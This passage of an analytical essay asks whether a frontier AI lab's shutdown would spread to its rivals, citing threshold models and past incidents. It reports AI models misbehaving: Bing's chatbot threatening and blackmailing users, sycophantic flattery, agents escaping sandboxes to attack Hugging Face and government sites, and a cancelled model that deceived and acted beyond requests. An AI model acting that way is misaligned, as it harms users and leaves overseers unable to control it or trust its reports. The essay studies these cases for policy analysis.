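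In both papers, the firms already know how dangerous the technology is, so when one stops, the other may learn about its intentions but not about the danger. A real shutdown could inform rivals about both, which is a reason to expect it to influence them somewhat more than it does in these models.

### From one lab to the next

With more than two labs, a shutdown could spread in steps. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks for them. If you know everybody's threshold, you can work out how many people will eventually join in.

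Suppose there are five labs, and A stops for reasons of its own. What happens next depends on the thresholds of the other four:

| How many labs must stop before each of the others does | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | All four follow, one after another |
| 2, 2, 3 and 4 | Nobody follows |
| 4, 4, 4 and 4 | Nobody follows |

The second row differs from the first only in one lab's threshold, which changes by one. The average threshold is almost the same, but now one lab shuts down alone instead of all of them stopping. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting together to how that interest is distributed. So even if a survey found that most lab leaders would like to slow down, it would be little help in predicting whether one lab's shutdown would spread.

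The last row matches Hassabis's answer at Davos. If A's threshold is also 4, the group is stable both when all five labs are racing and when all five have stopped. Thomas Schelling, who was working on similar models at about the same time, found that there can be several stable outcomes like this, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. One lab can't move the group from racing to stopping, but an agreement that they all stop together could. The three views of a lone shutdown are therefore partly a disagreement about thresholds. People who expect it to spread think some rivals have low thresholds. People who expect only a change of leader think at least one rival would keep going no matter how many others stopped. People who want an agreement first think most rivals have high thresholds but would stop if enough others did.

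The model fits labs imperfectly because it assumes that joining becomes more attractive as more people join. In the two-lab example, this holds when q is 10% but not when it is 2%. At 2%, B gains 30 by continuing against a racing rival and 40 by continuing after A has stopped, so A's shutdown gives B more reason to continue. The last lab still racing would have the market to itself, and a lab that cares mostly about that has no threshold.

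Counting labs also gives each one equal weight, although the leader's shutdown would probably matter more. The thresholds would change too. If A published alarming evidence, every other lab might need to see fewer others stop before it did. If B then stopped only because A had, its decision would add less than it seems to, because C would have one fewer competitor to fear but no new reason to think that the technology is dangerous.

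Granovetter's method also needs the thresholds as an input, and nobody outside the labs knows them. The labs may not know them either, since none has yet had to decide what to do after a leading competitor stopped permanently.

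## What followed earlier AI failures and withdrawals, from Tay to Grok

AI companies' products have often failed in public, and companies have occasionally taken one offline. Six cases between 2016 and 2025 show how other companies reacted, and in 2023 an open letter asked all of them to pause at once. Microsoft restricted Bing Chat, the most famous failure, but never withdrew it.

### Bing Chat

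In early February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft gave a small group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days, some testers got hostile replies. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), a student in Germany, Marvin von Hagen, got the chatbot to reveal its internal rules and its code name, Sydney, and posted them online. When he later asked what it knew about him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then the messages disappeared. It also claimed, without evidence, to have spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams.

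A stranger conversation reached the front page of the New York Times (Fortune, 2023). *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour exchange in which Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot replied that it wanted to be free and alive, and that it might like to hack computers and spread propaganda. After about an hour it wrote that it loved him, and it kept trying to persuade him that he was unhappily married. Roose admitted that he had pushed it towards such answers, and pointed out that it could talk about hacking but not do it.

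Some people wondered whether Microsoft should pull the chatbot. In The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said Microsoft had been irresponsible to release the chatbot so quickly, and that giving it to everyone without fixing it would be far worse. Microsoft treated the failures as part of testing. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that their conversation was "part of the learning process" and that nobody could have discovered such things in a lab.

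Amodei, whose rival company was about to launch its first chatbot, expressed a similar view that same week. He told a conference that you have to deploy a model to a million people before you discover some of what it can do. If companies expect to find faults by releasing products, a public failure gives them little reason to stop.

Microsoft thought long conversations were confusing the model. Its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day. The vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so the limit affected few of them.

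Microsoft soon began to loosen its limits on Bing chats. On 21 February, it said that users wanted longer chats back, and it raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day (*The new Bing and Edge*). The limits rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends, and to 20 and 200 by 25 March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023).

Microsoft was also giving the chatbot to more people. Five days after imposing the first limit, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* that the chatbot was coming to phones and Skype, and that more than a million people already had access. Morris (2023) reported in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* that almost anyone could use it by mid-March. In May, Microsoft removed the waiting list and counted more than half a billion chats since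 the launch.

Competitors also went ahead with releases. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot*, 2023). A week later Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the US and the UK. GeekWire reported that Microsoft also confirmed on 14 March that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 all along. So less than a month after Microsoft had to restrain Bing's chatbot, OpenAI released a newer version of the underlying model to a wider public.

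OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and considered waiting longer. Its safety document discusses "acceleration risk", the risk that a launch would speed up the race between labs. OpenAI asked expert forecasters what would reduce this risk, and one of their answers was to delay the launch by another six months. This modestly supports the idea that one lab's delay affects others, although the forecasters were judging how much a launch would speed rivals up, not whether rivals would stop.

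The launches show that no competitor cancelled its plans, but they don't show that competitors rushed to exploit Microsoft's embarrassment. Google had announced Bard before most of the strange conversations became public, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) mentions several months of private testing with partners. A lab might have quietly added a few weeks of testing because of Sydney without outsiders noticing.

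One of Microsoft's safeguards, its limit on the length of Bing conversations, does seem to have spread. Within five weeks, Google launched Bard with a similar limit. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) describes guardrails "like capping the number of exchanges in a dialogue". The post does not mention Bing, and Google's engineers may have noticed the problem with long conversations themselves.

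No government ordered Microsoft to stop. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March, but over privacy rather than anything like Sydney's threats.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was "a warning shot". If so, it is good evidence that a warning shot can get worldwide attention without slowing anybody down. It isn't evidence about the effect of a shutdown, because Microsoft didn't shut Sydney down. Withdrawing it would have been expensive, because millions of people were waiting for access and Wall Street analysts thought the product might take search customers from Google. If Microsoft had given that up, its competitors would have had to ask what it knew. Instead, the company with the most information about the fault added a limit and carried on, which signalled to competitors that the fault was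 manageable.

### The withdrawals and delays

The other five cases involved at least some holding back. The table sets them beside Bing Chat.

| Case | What went wrong | What the company did | Notable releases in roughly the next three months | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist posts and Holocaust denial | Microsoft took it offline within a day | Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots; Google announced its Assistant | Nothing notable |
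| GPT-2, February 2019 | Nothing yet; OpenAI feared misuse | OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months | GROVER, a similar model, without its large versions | US Congress heard testimony from OpenAI |
| Galactica, November 2022 | False science that sounded authoritative | Meta took the demo offline after three days | ChatGPT | Nothing notable |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Threats and declarations of love | Microsoft limited conversations | GPT-4, Claude and Bard | Nothing notable aimed at Bing |
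| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | OpenAI restored the earlier version within days | Claude 4 and Grok 4 | Nothing notable |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | xAI deleted posts, briefly took the chatbot offline and changed its instructions | Grok 4 the next day; GPT-5 in August | Turkey restricted the chatbot |

Tay was a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from the people who wrote to it, and some of them taught it to produce racist messages. Microsoft withdrew it and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Other companies could easily avoid the same fault by not letting strangers train their chatbots in public. A week after Tay's launch, Microsoft was promoting tools for building chatbots. Since the company had not lost confidence in chatbots, it would be odd to expect its rivals to have done so.

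GPT-2 is the only one of these cases in which a company withheld a model before anything had gone wrong. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that the model could write coherent paragraphs, and that the company would publish only a much smaller version because of "malicious applications", such as fake news and spam. The first version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI published the full model in November 2019.

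The full release strengthened critics' suspicion that OpenAI had wanted publicity, since the danger had apparently become acceptable in nine months. OpenAI could answer that it had used the time to study misuse with outside researchers and to work on detecting machine-written text. It may have both sincerely worried about the model and welcomed the publicity. The delay did not keep such models out of circulation. By November, as OpenAI acknowledged, other developers had released larger ones. It said it was keeping to its plan mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

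However, GPT-2 is also the case where others came closest to following a lab's example. OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face built a demonstration from GPT-2, discussed the ethics of releasing it, and decided not to publish the large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built GROVER, also withheld their largest models. These groups copied the restriction on release, but they didn't stop comparable work, since the GROVER team had already trained its model. They were also researchers with little to lose by waiting. Still, this is some evidence that one lab's restraint can become a norm, at least for a few months and among researchers without a product to sell.

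Meta's withdrawal of Galactica did not lead rivals or governments to stop developing such models. Meta had trained the language model on 48 million scientific papers and promoted it for summarising research and writing scientific articles, according to AIPressRoom. Users soon got it to produce nonsense in a scholarly style, including a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the team took the demo down because it was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter", Gizmodo reported. He was blaming the critics more than the model, so rivals had no reason to see the withdrawal as an admission that Galactica was dangerous.

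Meta only partly withdrew Galactica, since anyone could still use the model's code (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*). Two weeks after Galactica's launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also tended to make things up. About three months later, Meta shared a new model, LLaMA, with researchers, and somebody leaked it within days, according to the Future of Life Institute.

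The GPT-4o update affected far more people. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished rolling out the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

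OpenAI gave a fairly candid account of the cause. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so the company launched it anyway. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block future launches. Any lab that trained its models on users' approval could have learned from this, and may have done, but it would have responded by changing its tests or training signals. It had no reason to stop building models, because OpenAI itself had only returned to the previous week's version.

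In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed outdated code that made Grok too likely to copy extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model, KOST 103.5 reported in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that was right, other labs could learn nothing about their own models from the incident.

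xAI launched a more capable model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. It had planned this before the incident, but PolitiFact reported that some of the factors experts blamed for Grok's behaviour seemed likely to persist in the new version. Musk called the pace of AI development a little "terrifying" and said that Grok would be in Tesla cars within about a week, according to CBS News. Turkey restricted the chatbot because it had insulted the country's president. The US Defense Department, by contrast, announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

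### The letter that asked everyone to pause

The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4 on 22 March 2023, the day after Bard opened. The signatories included Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI. When the six months were up, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He also said he had not expected the letter to stop them.

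Axios thought the pause letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and that the debate had deepened public unease. Governments also became more active, though none of their new measures required a lab to stop training. The European Union strengthened its draft AI law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). But the institute has an interest in making its own letter look influential, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people anyway.

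The labs' response can't show how many would have followed if OpenAI had agreed to pause, although people often cite the letter as proof that labs won't pause. It could only have persuaded labs that were willing to go first. No lab stopped, so a lab willing to stop after a rival would have behaved exactly like one that would never stop.

### Was any of this a fair test?

None of the six cases combines a severe danger, a large sacrifice by the lab and published evidence that rivals' models share the fault.

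The GPT-4o update was arguably the most dangerous of these cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If flattery could seriously harm even one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people would have been at risk. That is a real danger, but it is far from the loss of control that would justify closing a frontier lab. Sydney's threats and Grok's posts were ugly, but neither chatbot could carry out a threat, and the danger from GPT-2 was only a prediction.

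No company gave up much. Tay was an experiment, and Meta said it had "no product plans" for Galactica. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and when it removed the GPT-4o update, its customers kept using ChatGPT. xAI had a better model on sale the next day. Withdrawing Bing Chat would have hurt Microsoft because the product was valuable, and Microsoft kept it running.

The evidence about rivals' models is more mixed. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 applied to any model that could write equally well, and this was the case in which other developers held something back. That is consistent with labs responding when they think a discovery applies to their own work, but one example from a small research community can't establish that they do. The explanation of GPT-4o's flattery also pointed to a risk for other labs, but OpenAI published no tests of those labs' models.

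Galactica is a counterexample, because evidence that rivals have the same problem won't stop them if they think the problem is tolerable. People in the field knew that language models invent facts, and Google's announcement of Bard included a mistake the chatbot had made about a houseplant. Developers accepted the shared fault and added a warning.

People who expect a lone shutdown to achieve nothing can cite this history, in which products failed or disappeared and competitors released new ones within weeks. Time reported that big technology companies had kept their language models behind closed doors while they worked to make them safer, until ChatGPT's success sent them rushing to market. OpenAI had released ChatGPT despite Google's restraint, and the release then helped to end that restraint. This is probably the most discouraging fact in the record, because it suggests that labs follow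 a rival into a market much more readily than out of one.

Dickens could reply that none of these cases is a fair test. Google held its models back without publicly claiming that they were too dangerous to build. The companies that withdrew something gave up only a demo or a few days of an update. People who think a trillion-dollar sacrifice would shock the world into stopping would have expected rivals to ignore the end of Tay, and so would people who think it would only change who leads. This history therefore gives neither group much reason to change its mind about a permanent shutdown.

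This reply seems right, but it defends only the claim that a very large sacrifice might make competitors stop. The record is fairly strong evidence that they will not stop because of an embarrassing failure or a withdrawal in which the company gives up little. It also probably overrepresents such withdrawals, since companies find it easiest to withdraw what they can do without. None of the six cases involved a company announcing that it had stopped training its models because of what one of them had done. OpenAI made such an announcement after its agents' break-ins in July 2026.

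## What rivals did when OpenAI paused training and cancelled a model in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models and once cancelled a model that was about to go on sale, each time because of something its models had done or might do. The pauses were short, and OpenAI kept working on its products. But these events are the closest there has been to a test of what rivals do when a frontier lab stops work because of a danger.

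### Two pauses and a cancelled model

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, and moved to shut them down. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment for testing models, and hundreds had joined the attack. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI called the hack "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Scientific American. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more unauthorised actions, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

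OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted the jobs one at a time as it made them safer. In late July it also began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next. By 7 August it was also worried about its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was good enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Much of the Astra work was therefore still on hold when OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, and so was its largest planned training run.

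The dates suggest that OpenAI's two-week training pause, at least, was a reaction to the Hugging Face hack, because it began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also named the hack first when it explained in August why it had slowed down. However, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The cause matters because if a written rule had stopped OpenAI, a lab with a similar rule and a similar model would have had reason to expect that it would have to stop too, whereas rivals can more easily blame an accident on someone else's carelessness.

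It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In the quarter to June, OpenAI's operating loss averaged about $15 million every three hours. The delay to its research presumably cost far more, but the company wrote only of "great cost and delays" and gave no figure. It did estimate that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

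On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had slowed down. The model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

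Another agent escaped on 20 September, during a test of its ability to search for information. It did not have permission to use the internet, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Nobody has reported any harm, but OpenAI had already spent weeks working to prevent such escapes. The company disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced a second pause. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that it had stopped "all inference for our most capable models". Inference means running a model, so this was broader than a pause in training.

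Three days later OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI made this decision because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had expected it to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. The model's willingness to act without checking back was therefore closely related to the independence that customers want from an agent.

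OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models. It had tightened security and barred the models from the internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had also used its strongest models to attack the new defences.

### What Anthropic paused, and when

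Anthropic also paused some training, but OpenAI's pause probably had little to do with it. The timing does fit the view that one lab's example moves its rivals. On 14 August, Anthropic still maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to its own safeguards. On 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed its own pause.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and had briefly stopped running its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks, but reported no halt to pretraining. By the end of August, both the outside and internal tests had resumed with stricter isolation and monitoring. Most of the reinforcement learning had also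 resumed, though some high-risk environments still awaited a manual review or better monitoring software.

The company cited its own accidents as the reason. On 30 July it had reported three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

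If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic began pausing its riskier training by about 10 August, before OpenAI described its own pause in detail and before Anthropic said publicly that it did not need to pause. Anthropic's actions and its statement are compatible, because it paused particular environments and denied that it had to pause whole models. However, anyone following only the announcements would have got the order of events wrong.

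Altman had already said in July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause, so Anthropic may well have known about the pause, but it played no visible part in Anthropic's response. Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure of the hack prompted it to investigate in July and made clear that it should strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, found some and paused. This is the best-documented case in the episode of one lab affecting another.

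Evidence from a rival can also be reassuring. Anthropic used details that OpenAI had made public to build simulations that drew on the Hugging Face attack. It deliberately trained one model on 80 flawed environments in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and that model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. Anthropic ran several of its publicly available models through the same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. It thinks a major reason is that it cleaned up its training environments in the spring. That may be right, but a competitor would also want to reach that conclusion. A lab that tests its own models after a rival's accident and sees a milder problem has learned something true about the danger, but it has also gained a reason to carry on.

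Some of what looked like a response to the summer's events, including OpenAI's accident, had begun before them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this effort began in April, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. In April the company also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating or broken tasks. The freeze couldn't have set much of an example for rivals, because Anthropic didn't describe it publicly until four months later.

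Anthropic's risk report of 14 August described an unreleased "Model 2", which did noticeably better than earlier models on many internal tasks and which the company didn't plan to sell. This could also be mistaken for a withdrawal, but Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Staff were using Model 2 "heavily", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A lab that keeps a model off the market but uses it to write code gives up some revenue without slowing its research.

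### The endorsements of 12 September

By early September, senior people at the labs were asking for somebody to slow them down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) collected several of their statements. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. On the day Coxon left, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

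On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of the four biggest American labs all backed slower development within nine hours. Amodei published his three-step plan for pacing at 10 a.m. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

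Agreement with the essay had spread very quickly, but agreeing required almost no sacrifice, and the essay specified that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic was the only company to take on a new safety duty that day, committing to embedded evaluators. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision may have been expensive, but it did not stop any training.

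The former Trump official David Sacks and other well-known technology commentators spent the day arguing that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Late that night, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

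Sacks's challenge to the labs to slow down on their own is a reasonable test of their sincerity, though a slightly unfair one. A lab that slowed down alone would face the objection Sacks had been promoting all day, that others would overtake it. As in an assurance game, a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not want to go first. But Sacks was right that the labs needed nobody's permission to slow down, and their record since then is mixed. OpenAI paused within two weeks, after another escape. Anthropic did not postpone a training run until 30 November.

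OpenAI's second pause gave the other labs an unusually good opportunity to follow, because their leaders had publicly said days earlier that the field should slow down. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and cancelled one that was nearly ready, but no rival is known to have paused or cancelled anything in response. The incident, in which an agent had put questions to a chatbot, may not have alarmed them enough to act. But if a promise to pace the frontier had meant matching each other's pauses, it would have applied here.

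No Chinese lab is known to have responded either. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". Chinese developers had little reason to copy a pause of a few weeks by a company months ahead of them, since the pause gave them time to catch up. Amodei had conceded in the essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down more than that.

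### The models that came out anyway

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What the labs released |
|---|---|---|
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (from late July); its largest planned run | |
| 1–3 September | Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Claude Fable 5.1; GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Training and running of its most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
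| October and November | Resumption of training announced on 23 October | Gemini 4; Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after describing its pauses. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI announced within hours that Astra had crossed the Critical line. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the escape of 20 September. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

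A release is limited evidence about a lab's caution, because the lab may have finished training the model before anything went wrong and can sell it while slowing work on the next. This could be true of both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It is a less plausible explanation for the November releases, because by then the labs had had two months to act on what their leaders said in September. Google, Meta and xAI also had delays in 2026, but reports attributed these to performance or infrastructure, so they don't count as following OpenAI.

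The cancellation had a limited effect on OpenAI's customers, who were due a new version of Astra in October and got one in mid-November. GPT-6.2 may differ a great deal from the model that failed, and if OpenAI fixed the deception in between, the delay was worthwhile. But to a rival deciding whether to respond, OpenAI had lost a few weeks of sales and was back in the market.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its lead by pausing in August either. It paused for two weeks and a month later launched Astra, which it considers the world's best model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the company's statement that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, though this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

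### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its biggest act of restraint, a six-week delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait before using new models for research. This was nine weeks after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and 15 weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause.

Anthropic's delay came some time after OpenAI's pauses, which makes it less likely that the company was copying OpenAI. Anthropic also gave its own reasons and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei was trying to set an example. He presented the company's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the rules he wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer. OpenAI's pauses may have made a delay easier to defend to colleagues and investors, but nothing Amodei wrote suggests that they caused it.

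Anthropic's delay is three times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. Anthropic also chose a fairly comfortable time for it, three weeks after launching Fable 5.2, when it had a new product to sell. This doesn't make the delay insincere, since a lab that wants to slow down will naturally do so when waiting does it the least harm. But outsiders still don't know what Anthropic would do if a rival had just released something better.

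By early December it was too soon to tell whether anyone would copy Anthropic. But Altman and Brockman insisted on building smarter AI, which doesn't suggest that OpenAI was about to postpone its next training run.

### What made the labs more cautious

The hack is the best-supported explanation for what rivals did. It prompted Anthropic's investigation, and Amodei said it was one of two things that had convinced him the field must slow down. He thought that a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI progress had been getting drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He did not cite OpenAI's decision to pause. A source told Axios in August that the hack had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely,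 which fits Amodei's account.

The events of early August offer a rough way to separate the hack's effect on rivals from the effect of OpenAI's restraint. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra, which had played no part in the hack, because of what the model might be able to do. If a leading lab's restraint were persuasive in itself, Anthropic should have shown some sign of reconsidering. A week later, in a 186-page report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason and still saw no need to pause its most capable models. This is only modest evidence, because a week is a short time and Anthropic had probably written most of the report before OpenAI's announcement, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

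Some people in the industry credited the two companies' pauses to the staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it by the start of September, including Amodei and Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asking whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story?" That seems doubtful, because the hack had prompted the letter, and OpenAI had started shutting down risky work as soon as it discovered the hack. The letter also asked the US government to help build a way to slow the whole field, and did not ask any lab to stop by itself.

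The letter probably affected how the companies talked. OpenAI described its two-week pause in August as "pacing model development", and Forlini noticed that the phrase echoed the letter. Once both labs had endorsed the letter, they had a respectable word for slowing down that didn't commit them to slowing by any particular amount.

Staff could also put pressure on OpenAI by leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Axios reported that the company had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, among others. If Freedman is right, OpenAI paused partly to keep its staff. Competition for cautious researchers could then push several labs towards short pauses at about the same time, without imitating one another. This pressure would be much less effective at sustaining a long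 halt, because the researchers who most want to build new models would start to leave instead.

Political pressure explains the endorsements of 12 September better than it explains the pauses. The midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with the threat from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen. A chief executive who believed this would want to be seen agreeing with Amodei but would not need to stop a training run. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

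OpenAI's pauses had a smaller influence, if any. They may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its own, since a lab looks less alarming when its rival has just admitted the same thing. Labs competing to look attentive to safety, as Nolan described, would gain as much from announcing a pause as from making one, which is a good reason to have someone check that they actually paused.

### The demand for verifiable pacing

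Outsiders learned of the pauses from the companies' posts and briefings. They could check very little of what the companies said about what had stopped, when it restarted and what had changed in between. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said the real test was whether OpenAI's restraint would survive commercial pressure.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. She argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. By that standard, the first pause was too short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in early September, 18 days before the next escape, that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading labs instead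 of one-off decisions, and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

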